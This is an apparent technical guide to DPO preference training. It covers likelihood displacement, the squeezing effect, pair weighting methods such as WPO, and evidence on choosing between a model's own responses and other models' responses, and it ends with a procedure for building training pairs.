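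The margin can also reach 10 if the chosen response falls by 50 and the rejected one by 150. Pan and colleagues prove that, if training can adjust each response separately, a DPO step raises any response that wins its comparisons more often than the current model predicts, and doesn't affect responses outside the dataset. A chosen response that always wins should then always rise. But in a real model, training can't adjust each response separately, because all responses depend on the same parameters.

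Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the loss falls but the chosen responses become less probable. Earlier researchers had blamed this on factors such as long responses, interference between examples or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, in which the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the models on the chosen answers, as developers commonly do.

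Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless, because variants such as "yes" gained probability instead. But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

This happens because of how the model's last layer computes logits. The model turns the prompt into a vector $h$, and the logit of each token $z$ is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, where $W_z$ is the token's own vector. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, including much of what makes "No" a negative answer.

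Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2.5, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". Adding the difference between the first two, (−0.5, −1), to $h$ changes the three logits by −1, −2.25 and +1. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would then become 42%, 6% and 52%. The loss has fallen because "No" went from twice as probable as "Never" to seven times as probable, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

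For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similarly a model represents the two responses. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts more displacement and means the model represents the two responses more similarly. Calculating the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. Because the score depends on the model's own vectors, the same pair can score high for one model and low for another.

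To test the score, Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range and trained three models on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict displacement.

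Displacement can also undo safety training. In one experiment, two models that already refused most unsafe requests each generated two responses per request, and refusals were labeled as better than non-refusals. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

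Each model had written both responses in its pairs, so using on-policy responses doesn't prevent displacement if the responses are too similar. Unlikely responses don't always cause displacement. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labeled responses from a range of other models, they found no displacement and no fall in refusals.

Filtering by CHES solved the problem in this experiment. Razin and colleagues normalized the scores for length, because the raw score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again when they kept more. The filter tended to remove pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer who already has refusal labels could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one of each.

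It is less clear how much displacement matters for ordinary instructions. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved models in general use, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to explain why DPO improves the text a model generates despite causing displacement. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes displacement as a critical issue and links it to pairs whose two responses are similar under the model.

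### The squeezing effect

Pushing down a response that is already unlikely can make most other responses less likely too, while the model's top choice gains probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

The cause is softmax. When training pushes down token $l$ with a step of size $\eta$, the logit of $l$ falls by $\eta(1 - \pi_l)$ and the logit of every other token $i$ rises by $\eta\,\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the current probability of token $i$. The most probable of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows a single step with $\eta = 1$ for a model choosing between four tokens, assuming that training changes the logits directly.

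| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains more than ten, mostly from B and C. If B or C would have been the better choice, the update has made the model worse. Pushing down A instead raises all three alternatives. The squeezing effect is therefore strongest when the rejected response is unlikely and the model is already confident about another response.

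The upward push on the chosen response doesn't simply cancel the downward push on the rejected one. Once the two responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the two pushes act on different predictions.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in six small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, using 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 5,000 from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of conversations. During DPO, every type of response they tracked became less likely, including rephrased versions of the chosen and rejected ones. To find out where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the model's top token at each position in the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen during SFT. The top tokens don't necessarily form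 a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on them could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

Squeezing can cause displacement, and some later work, such as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), uses the two terms interchangeably. But probability can move to a bad response even if the chosen responses become more likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in which the model's most probable response was bad and appeared in none of the pairs. DPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the bad response more likely.

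How DPO changes the average log-probability of chosen responses depends on both the model and the dataset. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) found that on Anthropic-HH it fell by 11.9 for Pythia-410M and by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it fell by 7.3 for Pythia-410M and rose by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B. Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B are about the same size but gave very different results on Anthropic-HH, so a developer can't predict the effect from model size alone.

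### How to check pairs against the model

A developer can look for these problems before training by running the SFT model on the prompt and each response and recording the log-probability of every token. Averages per token are better than totals for comparing responses of different lengths. A low percentile is also useful, since an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. Mouiche and Bahi use the 10th percentile of the token probabilities.

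The next step is to sample a few responses from the same model for each prompt and calculate the same figures for them. Each prompt needs its own comparison, because a model may be certain about the answer to an arithmetic question and very uncertain about the first line of a poem. If the model's own responses to a prompt average between −0.5 and −0.9 per token, a response at −0.8 is within its normal range and a response at −4 is far outside it.

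*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) approximates this comparison without sampling. If a model samples a token from its own distribution, the expected probability of that token is $\sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. Dividing the probability of the response's actual token by this number shows how typical the token is. If the model gives two tokens 50% each, the expected value is 0.5, and either token gets a ratio of 1. If the model gives one token 98% and the response uses another at 2%, the ratio is about 0.02.

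A developer could use these figures to set aside unlikely pairs. Zhang and colleagues, for example, discard a pair if either response has a perplexity above a threshold. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so an average of −0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, and −4 to about 55. But low probability isn't evidence of low quality. A response may be unlikely because it contains a fact or method the model hasn't learned, and a strict threshold would remove the pairs the model could learn the most from. CHES is a useful second check because two likely responses can still be too similar.

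Besides the margin and loss, the developer should track the absolute log-probabilities of both responses during training, preferably on held-out pairs, along with those of the model's top tokens. These log-probabilities help explain a growing margin.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Top tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises into the model's normal range | Falls | Little change | Training is working as intended |
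| Rises but stays far below that range | Falls or stays the same | Little change | The model is fitting the pair, but the response remains out of reach |
| Falls | Falls faster | Rise | Squeezing |
| Falls | Falls faster | No rise | Probability is moving to other responses |

In the last two cases, the developer needs to read new samples from the model to find out whether the responses that replaced the chosen ones are as good. Reading samples is worthwhile even when the training metrics look good. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, trained 225 models with DPO and found that loss, margin and accuracy didn't reliably predict the quality of a model's responses.

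### Remedies

If the chosen responses are unlikely, the most direct remedy is to fine-tune the model on them before DPO. SFT raises their absolute probability and keeps raising it for as long as they remain unlikely. Matrenok and colleagues found that the results depend on the quality of the responses. When they fine-tuned a Llama 8B model on the chosen responses in Magpie-Air, a dataset written by a stronger model, the Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.1% to 23.0%. When they used UltraFeedback, whose responses were worse than the model's own, the win rate fell to 9.8%. Mistral 7B's win rate fell on both datasets, by about 2 points on Magpie-Air and 14 on UltraFeedback.

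SFT can also help as preparation for DPO even when it does little by itself. For the Llama model on Magpie-Air, DPO alone raised the length-controlled reward-model score from 0.152 to 0.178, and SFT followed by DPO raised it to 0.190.

Ren and Sutherland proposed fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO. This makes the rejected responses less unlikely when DPO starts to push them down, which should reduce squeezing. In their comparison with ordinary SFT, the model with the extra training won 47% of comparisons before DPO. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Mouiche and Bahi later got less encouraging results on Pythia-410M, where the chosen responses fell by 12.2 with the extra training and 11.9 without it, although unrelated responses fell less with it.

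Another option is to give less weight to pairs that the model would be unlikely to write. Weighted preference optimization (WPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, starts from a thought experiment. Imagine sampling pairs of responses from the current model forever and keeping only those that appear in the dataset, so that their labels are known. Each pair would turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. WPO therefore multiplies the DPO loss by a weight for each response. Since the full probabilities are far too small to use, the basic weight is the average per token:

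$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

If both responses in a pair have an average log-probability of −4 per token, the pair gets a weight of about 0.0003, compared with 0.25 if both are at −0.7. The final version divides each token's probability by the expected value described earlier, so that the model's own responses get similar weights whether or not it is confident about the prompt. The weights change during training, but the gradient doesn't pass through them, so the model can't lower the loss just by making a pair less likely.

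WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral 7B model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using UltraFeedback pairs. Without the adjustment for confidence, the Mistral model reached only 22.0%. Average MT-Bench scores barely changed. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting them only by the chosen response was usually worse than ordinary DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of unlikely rejected responses causes the harm.

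WPO's weights are only an approximate correction. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an exact correction would also have to account for how likely the original model was to write each response. WPO is correct only if that model was equally likely to write any response, which is unrealistic. Its weights may still be a reasonable choice if the original model isn't available. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO also keeps the relative margin. It limits the damage from unlikely pairs but doesn't make it easier for the model to learn their chosen responses.

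Researchers have also changed the loss. Mouiche and Bahi push down on a rejected response less once its typical token probability falls below about 10%. On Pythia-410M, this turned the 11.9 fall in the chosen responses into a rise of 1.2, though the final margin was smaller. Language-model judges preferred the resulting models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty used to derive DPO.

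Matrenok and colleagues give each response its own target, based on how its reward compares with those of the reference model's responses, so the probabilities of two good responses can both rise. Their method beat DPO by 10 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, but by 3 points or less in their other three chat experiments. The target is still a gain over the reference model's log-probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, that gain is about 7 for a response with the highest possible reward, which would take the response at −800 only to −793.

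## Deciding between the model's own responses and other models' responses

The simplest way to avoid responses that a model is unlikely to write is to sample both responses in each pair from the model itself. But the model can then learn only from responses it already writes, and sampling and labeling these "on-policy" responses costs more than downloading a dataset. In 2024, several research groups concluded that on-policy responses were worth the cost. Later experiments found that whether they are worth it depends on the model, the dataset and the task.

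### The case for on-policy responses in 2024

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares offline and online training using the same loss, a relative of DPO called IPO. The offline version used a fixed dataset of pairs. The online version sampled new responses from the model throughout training, and a preference model picked the better ones. The preference model was trained on the same fixed dataset, so the online version used no extra human judgements.

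In both versions, the model's win rate against a fixed baseline rose and then fell as the model moved away from the starting model. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave a higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The peaks differed more for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena.

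Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gap. Neither the wider range of responses in online training nor the many mediocre responses in fixed datasets could account for it. The gap also persisted with larger models and with a loss that doesn't contrast two responses. Offline training made models better at telling which response in a pair was preferred, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training improved when the researchers filled the fixed dataset with responses close to the starting model's.

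Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when on-policy sampling is most useful, using language models and toy problems with a known reward. It helped most when the reference model was unlikely to write the best responses. Training can then move the model toward them gradually, with each new set of samples coming from a slightly better model. When the reference model already gave the best responses a high probability, a fixed dataset could be enough, even with ordinary SFT.

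*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates a risk of training without sampling. Suppose a model has three possible responses, and the reference model never gives the third. The data contain only one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss doesn't depend on the third response's probability, so probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90% can minimize the loss. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, would give the first response a probability of 100%, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives. Likelihood displacement is a milder version of this problem in real language models.

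### Two rounds of training

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) compared training on a model's own responses with training on other models' responses, using models at different stages of development. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through SFT and RLHF. The version of Zephyr they used had gone through SFT but not DPO. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, had no fine-tuning, so the researchers first gave it one pass of SFT.

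The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, each model answered the same prompts twice. PairRM, a small preference model, chose the better response in both kinds of pair, so the datasets differed only in their responses. Each model then went through two rounds of DPO with every combination of sources. In the second round, the on-policy responses came from the model that the first round produced. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

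| Responses used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (SFT only) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Others' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others', then others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Others', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then others' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback in the first round, and a second round on UltraFeedback added almost nothing. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own responses in the first round. After that round on UltraFeedback, training on its own responses raised its score from 20.8 to 33.3, while more training on UltraFeedback raised it only to 23.8. Zephyr scored lower after two rounds on its own responses than after one round on UltraFeedback.

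Phi-2 got worse with its own responses. However, all its results lie between 4.2 and 6.4, and Sun and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose result rose from 5.4 to 7.2 with UltraFeedback and fell to 4.9 with its own responses. Pythia-6.9B got slightly worse with either source in the first round. It is much larger than Phi-2 and about the same size as Zephyr, so size alone doesn't determine which responses a model should train on.

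### The stage hypothesis

To explain these results, Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model rarely writes responses that people would prefer, so it needs diverse examples from other sources. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it writes good responses often enough to learn from its own samples, and the quality of the responses matters more than their diversity. On this account, Llama was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Phi-2 stayed in the injection stage throughout, and training on UltraFeedback moved Zephyr from the injection stage to the fine-tuning stage.

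A weak model might learn little from its own responses because few of them are good. If 30% of a model's responses to a prompt are good, two samples will include at least one good response 51% of the time. If only 1% are good, that happens 2% of the time, and nearly every pair consists of two poor responses. Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling from the model is most useful when the best responses are unlikely, but this may be true only if the model sometimes writes responses that are better than its average.

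Other models wrote UltraFeedback's responses, which are also more diverse than a model's own and differ in quality. To separate these factors, Sun and colleagues built a control dataset for Zephyr by sampling two responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each pair was off-policy for Zephyr but came from a single model, as on-policy pairs do. The Llama responses were also better than UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama response to UltraFeedback's chosen one in 59% of comparisons, after correction for length.

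| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Gain in first round | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Sampled from Llama | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, the Llama pairs were no more useful than Zephyr's own, even though a stronger model had written them. This suggests that Zephyr benefited from something in UltraFeedback that the Llama pairs lacked, plausibly diversity. In the second round, the Llama pairs were much more useful than UltraFeedback, which fits the claim that quality matters more at that point. But Zephyr's own responses were more useful still, by four points. Higher quality is unlikely to be the reason, since Zephyr's win rate was below Llama's at the time. On-policy responses seem to have had a further advantage, perhaps because Zephyr was more likely to write them.

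The evidence about diversity is also indirect. Sun and colleagues measure diversity as the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over pairs. During training, this difference varied widely for UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for the other two datasets. A large difference could come from the responses' length as well as their content. Pairs from models of very different ability may also be easier for a small preference model like PairRM to label correctly, which would help Zephyr for a reason other than diversity.

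### The boundary test

Sun and colleagues also propose a test to determine which stage a model is in. For each prompt, they take two responses from the model and two from the dataset, and the preference model compares each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's. If the dataset's responses win more often across all prompts, the model is in the preference injection stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise, it should train on its own responses.

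Suppose a model's responses are compared with a dataset's four times on each of three prompts, and the model wins three comparisons on one prompt and one on each of the other two. The model then has $V_{\text{on}} = 5$ wins and the dataset has $V_{\text{off}} = 7$. The model has won 5/12, or 0.42, of the comparisons, so it should train on the dataset.

The table caption that defines the published score contradicts the algorithm. The caption gives the score as $V_{\text{off}}/(V_{\text{off}}+V_{\text{on}})$ and places a model with a score below 0.5 in the preference injection stage. But the algorithm places a model in that stage when $V_{\text{off}}$ is larger than $V_{\text{on}}$, which would put the caption's score above 0.5. The published numbers make sense only if the score is $V_{\text{on}}/(V_{\text{off}}+V_{\text{on}})$, the share of comparisons that the model's own responses win. Llama-3-8B-Instruct,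 for example, starts at 0.62 and Phi-2 at 0.23.

The test is based on a theory about whether the trained model and the preference model rank responses in the same order. A model usually assigns higher probability to its own responses than to other models' responses. Sun and colleagues found this in 84% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model. The two rankings therefore tend to agree when the preference model prefers the trained model's own response, so counting these wins is a good approximation of agreement.

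The researchers used 2,000 prompts and estimate that the test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training. Fewer prompts may be enough. Even if the four comparisons on a prompt provide no more information than one, the standard error of the score is at most 0.011 with 2,000 prompts and 0.029 with 300. With 300 prompts, a score of 0.62 would be clearly above one half, but a score of 0.47 would not be clearly below it.

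For DPO, the score identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases (five models with three starting points each). In the six cases involving Phi-2 or Pythia-6.9B, the two sources always differed by less than two points. The score was wrong for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. It was 0.58, so Zephyr's own responses should have been better for the next round, but they added 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for UltraFeedback.

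Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which GPT-4 Turbo preferred to UltraFeedback's in only 46% of comparisons after correction for length. This comparison was harder for Zephyr than the boundary test because it used only UltraFeedback's chosen responses, but the result may also mean that PairRM overrated Zephyr's responses. The score depends on the preference model and the dataset, so the same model can be in different stages relative to different datasets.

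The researchers repeated the experiment for the first three models with SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs. The score identified the better source in eight of nine cases, though in one of these the difference was only 0.1 points. In the ninth, Llama had a score of 0.66 after training on UltraFeedback, but its win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when it trained on its own responses. The same sequence had worked well with DPO.

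### Responses from a much stronger model

UltraFeedback includes responses from many weak models, so a model's own responses may win simply because they are better. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead compares on-policy responses with those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models it trains. It samples five responses per prompt from each source and uses the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst of each five.

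A Mistral 7B model that had gone through only SFT reached a much higher length-controlled win rate when trained on Qwen's responses than on its own. Qwen wrote all the responses in its pairs, so they lacked the diversity of UltraFeedback's. A model at this early stage may therefore not need diverse responses if their source is strong enough, even though the Llama pairs weren't especially useful to Zephyr.

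Two models with more training did slightly better with their own responses than with Qwen's, even though Qwen's had higher rewards. The typicality column in the table is the ratio from *WPO*, which is close to 1 for responses typical of the model.

| Trained model | Responses | Average reward | Typicality | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
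| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own, with Qwen's first tokens | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 | 37.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Own, with Qwen's first tokens | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

InCo-DPO combines the two sources within a single response. Qwen generates the first two to eight tokens, and the model being trained generates the rest at a slightly lower sampling temperature, which favors its most likely tokens. A few tokens from Qwen raised the reward considerably. Longer openings made the responses less typical of the model being trained and raised the reward little further. After about 50 tokens, the reward began to fall.

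Gemma did better with this method than with its own responses on all three sets of prompts and with all three outside models that Wang and colleagues tried. With openings from Athene-70B, Gemma scored 70.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.2 when Athene wrote the complete responses. However, Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their method but took the settings for on-policy training from earlier work, so some of the gain may come from this tuning.

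A higher reward also doesn't guarantee a better response. In one example, the model declined a request to describe a specific event when it responded on its own, but described one in detail after the borrowed opening "A few years ago". The second response got a higher reward, but it would be a bad example to train on if the model had invented the event.

Matrenok and colleagues provide separate evidence that the quality of the outside responses matters. They tried each training method with a dataset's responses and with new ones from the starting model. On Magpie-Air, where a stronger model had written the dataset's responses, most methods did best with those. On UltraFeedback, where the dataset's responses were of lower quality, most did best with the starting model's.

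Which responses worked better also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. When Matrenok and colleagues trained a Llama model on Magpie-Air with their own method, on-policy responses were better with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.003$, which lets the model move much further from its starting point, the dataset's responses gave the best results overall. They warn that such a weak penalty might not be stable in a large training pipeline that covers many tasks.

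*CroCo* (2026) puts more emphasis on which model wrote the responses. Training EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, improved it by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. Training it on its own pairs improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper concludes that the source of the responses, not their quality, explains the difference. But aya-3B is much smaller, so its responses may also have been worse, and this experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

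### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

An average over all prompts can hide differences between tasks. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, using a large reward model to label both. They then split the AlpacaEval 2 prompts by task.

On-policy training was 5.7 points better on math and 7.0 points better on coding. Off-policy training was 2.9 points better on creative writing and 3.3 points better on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi also grouped the results by response length, which didn't explain the pattern. They suggest using on-policy responses for tasks with answers a developer can check, and off-policy responses for tasks where people's preferences differ. This is a reasonable starting point, but each of the four categories contains only part of the benchmark's 805 prompts.

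Across all prompts, the two sources led to almost equal scores, 27.3 for on-policy training and 27.9 for off-policy training. Sun and colleagues had found a gap of more than six points with the same dataset and a slightly older Llama model. The two groups used different preference models and training settings, so a developer can't assume that a published gap will hold in a new setup.

### Mixing the two sources

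If the two sources help with different tasks, a model might benefit from both. Li and Khashabi mixed them in equal parts, keeping the total number of pairs the same.

| Trained model | Prompts | Others' responses | Own responses | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
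| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The mix scored 6.0 points higher than the average of the two single sources for the Tulu model and 3.0 points higher for the Llama model. It also did better than two more complicated ways of combining the sources. When Li and Khashabi varied the proportions on UltraFeedback, an equal split gave the best results for both models.

Li and Khashabi also tried to get the same benefit by making the model's own responses more diverse. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the Llama model's win rate from 26.9 to 26.2, and prompting it for different answers lowered it to 21.4. The responses became more varied but also worse. Outside responses can add variety without this loss of quality, especially if the developer selects them carefully. In another experiment, they kept only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest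 total reward and mixed them with an equal number of on-policy pairs, which improved the results further.

Pan and colleagues tested smaller shares of on-policy data, using the model's own outputs as rejected responses. They trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts with either high-quality or low-quality chosen responses. Each result is the average of three runs.

| Quality of chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
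|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

On-policy data helped more when the chosen responses were good. Increasing its share from 10% to 20% made no real difference. Better chosen responses added at least 8.7 points, more than on-policy data did in either row. With high-quality chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 58.6 to 56.7.

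Pan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable, but they base this on earlier work and didn't test shares above 20%. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did very well with two rounds of on-policy data alone. These studies don't establish a general best ratio, partly because Li and Khashabi mixed complete pairs while Pan and colleagues added on-policy rejected responses.

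Mixing the model's own responses with another model's can also make results much worse. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama with WPO, choosing pairs from four of the model's own responses and one from Qwen. Gemma scored 72.3 on AlpacaEval 2, but Llama scored only 36.1, compared with 48.1 when it was trained with ordinary DPO on its own responses.

### A decision procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who has a dataset of pairs and can also sample from the model.

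1. Run the boundary test on at least a few hundred prompts, using the preference model that will label the training pairs. Then compare the model's responses with only the dataset's chosen responses, using a second judge that corrects for length. The test has a good record, but all the evidence comes from one research group, one dataset and one preference model. The second comparison might have caught the Zephyr error, though nobody has tested it as a general rule.

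2. If the model's responses clearly lose, start with the dataset. The results for Zephyr, Mistral 7B and Magpie-Air support this. The evidence is weaker for models like Phi-2 and Pythia-6.9B, which gained little from either source. First check that the chosen responses aren't too unlikely for the model.

3. If the model's responses clearly win, train on those. The experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it support this, as do the comparisons by Tang and colleagues. The benefit ranges from about one point to more than ten, and is likely to be smaller when the outside responses are very good.

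4. If the result is close, or the model has to handle many kinds of tasks, try an equal mix and a mix with 10–20% on-policy data. Use more on-policy pairs for math and coding, and more outside pairs for open-ended writing. The evidence for mixing comes from two models that both derive from Llama 3.1, and the evidence for dividing the data by task comes from a single benchmark. If a stronger model is available, borrowed openings are another option, with good results on several models but from only one research group.

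5. After each round of training, sample new responses and run the test again. Switching sources at the right time made a difference of almost ten points for Zephyr, but the test also gave its one wrong answer for DPO on a second round with this model.

6. Before paying for a full set of on-policy pairs, train on a small sample from each source with the intended loss and $\beta$, and compare the results on new prompts. This is the most direct evidence a developer can get, because the results change with the loss, the KL penalty and the judge. A small trial can still miss problems that appear only with more training, and a test of general helpfulness won't show whether the model has become less safe.

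## Building pairs from the model's own responses

Once a developer has decided to train a model on its own responses, the next task is to turn samples into preference pairs. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model. For *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of Japanese language models, the developers sampled four per prompt.
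2. Score each response with a reward model, a language-model judge or, for tasks such as math, an automatic check of the answer.
3. Skip any prompt whose responses all get the same score.
4. Pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.
5. Remove pairs with an unwanted difference. The LLM-jp-4 developers drop a pair if one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model doesn't simply learn to write at greater length.
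6. Train the model on the pairs with DPO.
7. Sample new responses from the trained model and repeat. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which this repetition greatly improved the results.

*BEACON* (2025) tries to reduce sampling by starting with three responses per prompt and using their scores to decide how many more to draw, up to 16.

An automatic check only sorts responses into right and wrong, so a prompt yields a pair only if the model produces both kinds. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge actions in graphical interfaces from images taken before and after each action. The researchers sampled five responses for each of 880 examples and formed at most two pairs per example. This gave them 559 pairs, so at least 321 examples produced none. They also note that a response with the right verdict can still contain a wrong explanation, which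 the model would learn from.

### Which two responses to pair

Developers commonly pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Drawing more samples should help by raising the highest score, but it usually lowers the lowest score too. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of 5 scores averages about $\mu + 1.2\sigma$ and the lowest about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$. With 200 responses, the averages are about $\mu + 2.7\sigma$ and $\mu - 2.7\sigma$.

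In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this rule works less well when the number of samples grows too large. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with ArmoRM and trained on the best and worst for each prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.9% with 2 samples per prompt to 45.2% with 5 and 46.9% with 20. It then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though the training loss was lower than with 5.

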